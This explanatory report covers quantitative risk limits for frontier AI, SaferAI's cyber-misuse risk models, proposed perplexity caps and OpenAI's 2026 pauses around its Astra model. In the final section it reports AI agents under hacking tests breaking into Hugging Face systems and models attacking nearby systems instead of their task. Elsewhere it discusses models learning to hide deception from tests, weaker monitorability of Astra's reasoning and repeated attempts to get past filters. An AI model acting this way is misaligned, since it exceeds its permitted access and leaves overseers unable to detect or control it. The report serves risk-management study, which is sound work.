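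To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, a company states the limit, maps the routes by which an ability could lead to harm, and works out how capable a model can become before the estimated risk exceeds the limit. North Atlantic planners did much the same when they turned a collision target into limits on aircraft track errors. AI companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe without estimating how likely that is, which can make a threshold too strict if attackers would probably fail for other reasons.

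A common limit would also make thresholds for different risks consistent. Without one, a company may unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons. And a regulator who sets only the limit can let companies find cheaper safeguards, as the British landing requirement let aircraft designers choose their equipment.

Koessler and colleagues would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. A company could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax if it distrusted the estimate or if the capability had large benefits. This is sensible given the estimates, but it weakens one of their arguments. They want companies to fix limits in advance so that nobody can decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable, yet a company that may overrule its limit can still decide that.

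The limit also needs to specify the period and the kinds of harm it covers. Developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit on harm within 12 months of a model's release could miss most of the danger. A limit on one kind of harm should be lower than a limit on several together. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million, which left the total almost unchanged.

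### From a yearly tolerance to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets a measurable standard for safeguards. It starts from a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a stated amount of damage. A risk model then links the tolerance to pairs of thresholds, each specifying how strong the safeguards must be once an AI model reaches a given level of ability. Any two of the risk tolerance, the ability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Under the framework, a company that can't make its safeguards strong enough has to stop development until it can.

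In the paper's one fictional example, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need "security level 3" protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The paper doesn't show how to calculate one percentage from the other, but an example with invented inputs can.

1. The tolerance is a 1% chance per year that criminals cause $500 million in damage because of the model's help. That is about 0.01 expected attacks a year.
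2. Each year, 20 criminal groups attempt an attack on this scale and try to use the model.
3. Unrestricted help would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, which adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 expected attacks a year.
4. This is 20 times the tolerance, so the safeguards have to stop 95% of the groups from getting help.

The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger model. The last column applies the zero-failure bound, used earlier for driverless miles, to expert testers' attempts to get past the safeguards.

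| Added chance of success per group | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Groups the safeguards must stop | Failed test attempts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percentage points | 0.01 | None | – |
| 1 percentage point | 0.2 | 95% | 59 |
| 5 percentage points | 1 | 99% | 299 |

The capability threshold in this example is the level of ability that adds 0.05 percentage points, since a model below it meets the tolerance without safeguards. Campos and colleagues suggest finding that point on a real test through structured surveys of experts, who would judge which hacking tasks a model must be able to complete before it raises a criminal group's chances by a set amount.

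If there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals the model and gives all 20 groups unrestricted access, theft contributes 0.004 expected attacks. That leaves 0.006 of the tolerance for groups that get past the filters, so the filters have to stop 97% of groups.

The test results also depend on each attempt being independent. If one person publishes a trick that defeats the filters, all 20 groups can use it. A company would therefore need to pass the test before release and also find and block such tricks quickly.

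### What laws and company frameworks require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. They can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define criteria for acceptable risk, normally as tiers of model capability, and add a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards. Each company chooses its own criteria and the size of its margin, but must give reasons for both.

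California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague, since precise ones are easier to violate.

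OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both sets of rules. It has three tiers of ability for hacking, for biological and chemical weapons, and for loss of human control. For instance, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

OpenAI's safety margin consists mainly of cautious assumptions. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and it treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm, and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But its rules for accepting risk rely on "holistic judgment" and don't specify an acceptable probability of harm.

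Company frameworks do often describe how severe a harm they have in mind.

| Framework | Harm covered |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, among other severe harms |
| xAI, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
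| Anthropic, 2025 | Catastrophic harm that a model makes far easier than other available tools do |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | "Severe harm", without a definition |

None of these definitions sets a number for acceptable risk, because none includes a probability. A company could accept a one in ten chance of 50 deaths or insist on one in a million, and either policy would fit OpenAI's definition. The 2025 review of 12 companies found no risk tolerance that combined severity with probability, and no measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Google DeepMind came closest to the pairs that Campos and colleagues propose, since it matched some capability levels to recognised levels of security and gave reasons. It declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

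### What experts thought of risk limits

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such limits should work. They invited 268 members of an OECD expert network and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and 166 of these 379 people took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), including statements about who should set thresholds and what should happen when a system exceeds one.

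| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should help set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
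| Exceeding a risk threshold should strictly rule out deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts therefore supported risk limits but doubted that anyone could yet estimate risk well enough to enforce them strictly. They were lukewarm about the indirect use that Koessler and colleagues favour, which is to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. Participants from companies were slightly against this (−0.08), while the others were in favour (0.70). The comparison is weak, however, because the published company averages are all multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that they may come from as few as 12 people.

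The questionnaire included no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that they are. The answers are also more than two years old.

### Objections to copying aviation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, agrees that risk limits would offer the most direct link to harm. But its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that aviation could use them because it had accident data and understood how equipment fails, while AI has little history and may fail in new ways. Some experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit raised the same problem, according to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, and others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The think tank CFG adds that several dangerous industries adopted risk limits surprisingly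 late, often after an accident had harmed the public.

The British target for automatic landing partly supports this reply, since regulators also set it before airlines used the technology. But they could start from a record of accidents with human pilots, and engineers could test each component until it failed. For an AI-assisted biological attack, both the baseline rate and the chance of success at each step are largely guesses. The main difficulty is therefore the shortage of measurable events that precede a disaster, more than the newness of the technology.

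Another objection is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee or control. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem whenever an act has remote consequences, and handle it by limiting which consequences count. A regulator could start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held responsible. This would make the task more manageable but would leave out harms that build up from many small incidents, such as fraud.

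Unreliable estimates are a harder problem. In the cyberattack example, the expected number of attacks depends on how many groups try, how much the model helps them and how often they get past the safeguards. If each of these inputs is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 50. When the estimate is 0.01 attacks a year, the true rate could easily be one attack every 5,000 years or one every two years, so a 1% limit can't separate safe models from dangerous ones.

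Companies also have an incentive to choose whichever end of such a range suits them. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into steps and giving each step to different assessors, so that no one can easily skew the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates. These measures would reduce bias but would not supply the missing data.

A company that relies on a capability threshold instead of a numeric risk limit accepts an unknown chance of disaster, as did the people who set radar separation between aircraft at three miles. Researchers would learn from even a poor calculation of that chance which assumptions most need measuring.

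### Marginal risk when several companies add to it

For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to a chosen baseline. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said in its 2025 framework that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. Meta's framework covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

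A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter inconveniences honest users and prevents little harm. But if two companies release equally dangerous models at about the same time, removing either model would leave the risk nearly unchanged. Each company could therefore report a marginal risk close to zero, although together they created all of the added danger. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might each behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

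A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools used in OpenAI's second biological tier, avoids this problem but doesn't settle how companies should share the total risk. If each of 12 developers had an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 11% a year. Keeping the total at 1% with equal shares would limit each developer to about 0.08%. No company can work out its share alone, because that share depends on how many other developers there are and what risks they take.

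### Who may set a limit on risk to everyone

Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as the total risk society will accept, and think regulators should set it through a democratic process. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice. The surveyed experts preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were mildly against leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42).

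The objection to letting AI companies set their own risk limits is that they collect the revenue while people who never use their products share the danger. Companies can also withdraw those limits. Anthropic committed in its 2025 framework to pause training if it could not meet its safety requirements, but dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Neither AI companies nor governments could set a good limit alone, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure. National regulators also have limited reach, since someone could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in Europe. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its own risk tolerance and justify any departure from the norms of other industries.

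Existing risk limits in other industries vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. A government that based its AI limit on these precedents could therefore defend numbers that differ by a factor of 100,000. It would still have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI.

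### The proposal to limit perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

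OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a long text, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options.

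OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

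Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to relying on loss alone. Developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned only to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for good results on tasks, which can greatly increase its abilities without changing the measured loss. The table gives figures from Kaplan's post as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

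| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but a lower index than o1 or o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could change their measured loss by altering their training data or the test format, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Each company tests on its own code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

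Such a limit could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that openly available reasoning models with a given perplexity gain capability about half as fast as the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this held at the leading companies, limiting perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would apply exactly, since companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

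The measure has practical advantages over a risk estimate. A company can forecast the loss before it trains a model, and it doesn't need to guess how many terrorists there are. A general limit on ability also gives some protection against dangers that nobody has thought to model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. OpenAI's essays don't name an outside body to check the figures.

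Perplexity can't serve as a risk target. If a company offers one copy of a model behind strong filters and releases another for anyone to download, the two copies have the same perplexity but very different risks. Perplexity doesn't measure who uses the model, what harm they might do, or how likely a safeguard is to stop them. Planners derived limits on North Atlantic track errors from a risk target. To derive a loss limit of 0.76 the same way, someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable and estimate how much to expect from a model at that loss with its safeguards in place.

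## Estimating the risk of AI misuse with quantitative models

The Reich model estimated collision risk from navigation errors that radar could measure. The closest equivalent for AI comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit, which published a method and nine models of cyberattacks in December 2025.

SaferAI's models start from scores on hacking tests, which are also easy to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability score is only an input to a risk model. Reich could calculate collision risk from track errors mostly by geometry. No such formula connects a test score to the damage criminals cause, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate the connection.

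### From a scenario to an expected loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose representative scenarios, because nobody can model every possible attack. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They then estimate how many groups carry out such attacks, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. Multiplying the four numbers gives an expected yearly loss. They do this first for attackers who get no useful help from AI, and then for attackers with AI of a given ability.

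The chance that an attack succeeds takes the most work to estimate, because an attack has several steps. Safety engineers use two standard diagrams for such sequences. An event tree starts from an initial event and branches forward wherever something can succeed or fail. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

SaferAI simplified this to a chain in which the attacker must complete every step, because a full tree would need more estimates than experts could supply. Each step's probability assumes the attacker has completed the previous step, so analysts can multiply the probabilities even though the steps are related. If an attacker can try two independent methods for the same step, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, two methods that each work 30% of the time give a 51% chance.

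Small improvements at each step in the chain compound. If nine steps each succeed 74% of the time, the chance that all nine succeed is about 7%. If AI raised each step's success rate to 80%, that chance would double to about 13%.

A Bayesian network links these estimates. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each variable has probabilities that depend on the state of its causes. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the test scores to the number of groups, the number of attempts, the steps of the attack and the damage. An analyst enters a score, and the network gives the matching estimates. Because these are ranges, a computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from them at random. Lloyd and Scott applied the same method to the proposed 90 nm spacing.

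### Ransomware against small companies

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe one scenario in full. Professional criminal groups of about ten people break into small and medium-sized companies, copy and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. Without AI, the expected loss is

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

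The damage figure consists of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for the ransom. The ransom amount assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Even these inputs are uncertain, since security companies' figures for the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million.

To include AI in its risk model, SaferAI used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each of several benchmark tasks, experts imagined that attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and every easier one.

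Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty, so the analysts needed a rule to convert a system's results into a point on their difficulty ranking. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system with published BountyBench results had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. These ranks add up to 113. The analysts treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. This rule is fairly arbitrary and gives little credit for the three solved tasks that were much harder than the 14th.

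The table shows the results for the best AI as of October 2025. Language models playing the part of experts supplied these estimates. Five percent of simulated results fell below the low value, and five percent fell above the high value.

| | Without AI | With AI: low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
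| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $279,000 | $703,000 | $1.84 million |
| Yearly loss, including ransoms | $102 million | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |

The chance of success looks lower with AI only because the columns measure different things. The 6.4% without AI is the product of the best guesses for each step, while the 1.6% with AI is the peak of a lopsided distribution. Multiplying the most likely value for each step with AI gives about 11%. The distribution of yearly losses is also lopsided. The worst 5% of outcomes alone add at least $87 million to the average, so the average is probably well above $103 million.

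For AI that could solve even the hardest test tasks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for "current" AI are also more than a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since.

### How uncertainty compounds

SaferAI's formula has four uncertain inputs, one more than the invented cyberattack example. If each of the four is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by √4 = 2 powers of ten, or a factor of 100. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

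If the errors in the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the best estimate has to be about 2,000 times below a risk limit to give 95% confidence that the real loss is within the limit.

SaferAI's ranges are narrower. The high value is about 16 times the low value for the number of groups, 8 times for attempts, 34 times for the chance of success and 7 times for recovery cost. Combining these as independent errors gives a 200-fold range for the yearly loss, as the simulation did. If all four errors went in the same direction, the range would be about 29,000-fold.

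The errors are probably correlated to some extent. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that an AI system good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, partly because estimating correlations takes a lot of work. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten inputs have 45. As a precaution, SaferAI drew all the values in each simulated run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together.

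### How the experts reached their estimates

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting experts' judgements as numbers. SaferAI tried it on a small scale in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked Cybench results to one input of a risk model. For the full ransomware model, SaferAI used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss each other's reasons and then answer again.

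SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten inputs at five levels of AI ability. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. Experienced forecasters led the discussion between rounds.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities. Some thought AI would bring in few new criminals, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established ransomware operation, which may demand a deposit. Others expected newcomers to work alone. AI could also save groups a lot of technical work, but they might not attack more often if doing so would attract the police. These disagreements are about how criminals behave, so better tests of AI's hacking ability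 would not settle them.

The experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. Experts should usually give wider ranges when their estimates are further from everyone else's. SaferAI measured the correlation between the two for each expert and found values from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

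Because this process takes weeks or months, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The model played the part of five invented experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the model did, in some cases over ten times as much. The simulated results in the table may therefore be too low.

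In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the estimated loss. It reduced the loss in the other two, which were state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, SaferAI used a curve whose average is

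(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest values are 4, 10 and 60, their weighted average is about 17. Cutting the highest value to 16 lowers that average to 10, although the most likely value hasn't changed. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, so the estimated risk could fall even when they expected AI to make little difference.

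*Scalable Delphi* (2026) aims to test such simulated panels more rigorously, and cites an earlier study in which the panels' ratings agreed only moderately with people's. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the tool for estimating the risk is the same kind of system as its source. More capable models might recognise that they are helping to assess AI and give biased answers.

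### Checks against real attacks

SaferAI compared only its baseline with real incidents. The ten groups in the scenario would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If the roughly 3,000 people who work for such gangs all brought in ransoms at the same rate per person, the total would be $600 million. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are reassuringly close for such a rough calculation, but the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the estimated loss.

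Nobody has tested the models' estimates of how much AI adds to the risk. Incident records rarely show whether attackers used AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because there will soon be few attacks made without AI for comparison. Murray and colleagues argue that yearly totals could easily refute a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage. A doubling would be much harder to detect, since one survey found that the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

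The most severe scenarios have no historical record. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed in *Threat Modeling*, a collection from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers an attack that cuts off electricity to about 100 million people for a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid. North Atlantic planners had to extrapolate much less, because their radars had recorded aircraft 50 to 70 nautical miles off track.

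### The missing safeguard

The spacing between tracks is a variable in the Reich model, so planners could calculate the risk at 120, 90 and 60 nautical miles. SaferAI's models have no equivalent variable for a deployment restriction. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, because people can still get round most safeguards. Developers therefore can't use the models to estimate how much the risk would rise if they relaxed a filter.

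Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets access, which would make some comparisons fairly robust. If a filter that stops 95% of attackers is replaced by a looser one that stops 80%, the share who get through rises from 5% to 20%, and the loss that AI adds quadruples. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of groups or the damage per attack, as long as the looser filter doesn't attract more attackers. Deciding whether the higher loss is acceptable still requires an estimate of its absolute size.

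SaferAI also leaves out how defenders would respond. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that AI also helps defenders, and that its overall effect on cybercrime could even be beneficial. If so, a restriction that also blocks defenders could increase the damage.

### The 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with the one Jackson and five others set out in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). SaferAI models individual attacks from start to finish. Jackson's approach uses a Bayesian network to model the wider situation, including defences, and estimates the probability that a threat exceeds a limit. Crossing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

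The broader network can show how attack and defence affect each other, but its arrows can't form loops, so it needs extensions to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to one another. It can also become unmanageably large. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024.

The workshop participants expected to need several models. Climate scientists already combine models with different assumptions. A regulator who wants to know whether a system exceeds a limit may need a different model from a developer choosing between safeguards. Two AI risk models might give very different damage figures and still identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which would be enough for the developer but not for the regulator.

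One of the paper's research priorities is determining whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Any set of scenarios leaves some out, so the total tends to be too low. This is a serious problem for a safety case, where an estimate below the limit is supposed to be reassuring. Jackson and colleagues also want benchmarks designed for particular scenarios, common standards for reporting test results, and more research on whether simulated experts are reliable.

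Another priority is to test parts of a model by experiment. Researchers can give some novices access to an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do on a hacking exercise. Such trials would replace an expert's opinion with a measurement, so they are probably the most direct way to make these models more like the collision model. But Murray and colleagues note that nobody can run a realistic trial with elite state hackers, or with AI that doesn't exist yet.

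The paper's recommendations for institutions include independent evaluators, legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and shared systems for reporting incidents. Participants pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives airlines and crews a neutral place to report problems they might not tell a regulator. They also thought an organisation should not audit a developer it sells other services to.

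### Whether the numbers are worth having

Sceptics can object that the scenarios nobody has thought of may be the most dangerous, that there are too few incidents to calibrate the estimates, and that a figure such as $103 million looks far more exact than it is. Adding detail to a model can make this worse. Some workshop participants doubted that such poor data justified complex models, because the results could depend heavily on badly supported assumptions.

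A former ExxonMobil risk assessor made a related criticism in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay for MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the assessor pointed out that AI lacks the failure data other industries have. The assessor also knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

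The essay also distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre on the road is evident, but a flat spare may go unnoticed until someone needs it. Training an AI model to pass tests for deception could turn evident failures into hidden ones, because the model may learn to conceal its deception. The measured failure rate would then fall while the danger stayed the same or grew. This problem concerns loss of control more than criminal misuse, but it would undermine any risk model that relies on those tests.

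SaferAI replies that companies already make these judgements without showing them. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, two people who disagree about whether a company's safeguards are sufficient may disagree about the chance of a disaster, or about whether a 5% chance is tolerable, and a written estimate would show which. Early estimates for nuclear reactors were poor too, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism and led to better ones.

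*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* adds that an explicit structure lets experts see which step they disagree about. It acknowledges that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation, and says the modellers are adding other evidence, such as tests on simulated computer networks.

This is a good argument for building the models, but a weaker one for basing decisions on their totals. Nuclear engineers could improve their estimates by observing how often pumps and valves failed. Much of SaferAI's result depends on how criminals will behave, and criticism can't correct a wrong estimate of that without new data. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, required firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events in addition to using probabilities. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because they don't understand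 well enough how their models work.

Insurers face a similar shortage of data when they cover terrorism. The US government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. If several insurers estimated the damage from the same scenario, regulators could see how far the estimates differed. Regulators would still need to know how likely the scenario was before they could compare it with a risk limit.

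## OpenAI's decisions to resume training and release Astra in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused some of its training, restarted it, released a more capable model called Astra, then paused and restarted training again. During that time, it decided four times that it could lift a restriction.

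| Decision | Condition | When OpenAI published the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Resume some training after two weeks | Harden research systems and extend monitoring | Afterwards, on 18 August |
| Restart the largest training run on 28 August | Validate the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment | Ten days before |
| Release Astra on 3 September | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | In its 2025 safety policy |
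| Resume training on 1 October | Close a gap in network restrictions and test for others | A few days before |

None of these conditions contains a number, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

### The Critical threshold and the August restart

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a capability threshold called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It stopped all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

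OpenAI's framework already required a pause at the Critical level so that the company could work out further safeguards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI applied this rule cautiously, pausing before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

But the framework did not specify which safeguards would be enough, so OpenAI wrote much of that standard while Astra was on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves. The policy also gave no details of its capability tests, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025.

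On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, the company isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. The public heard about the pause only after it had ended, so no outsider could compare the result with a condition set in advance.

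OpenAI kept the largest planned run on hold, this time with a public condition for restarting it. It would first use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, validate the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence it needed. It restarted the largest run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but does not report what the smaller runs showed.

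### The evidence for releasing Astra

*Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had solved every task in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

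Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could release such a model only if its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The framework defines severe harm only by its size, such as thousands of people killed or badly hurt. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but it has not said what probability of severe harm it would accept.

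The evidence OpenAI published is mostly comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals when users tried to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tests in which the model tried to attack nearby systems instead of doing its task | 56% | None |
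| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |
| How well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning | – | Worse than Sol |

The share of forbidden requests that got past the model fell from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, eight would give about an even chance of at least one success, and 34 would give a 95% chance.

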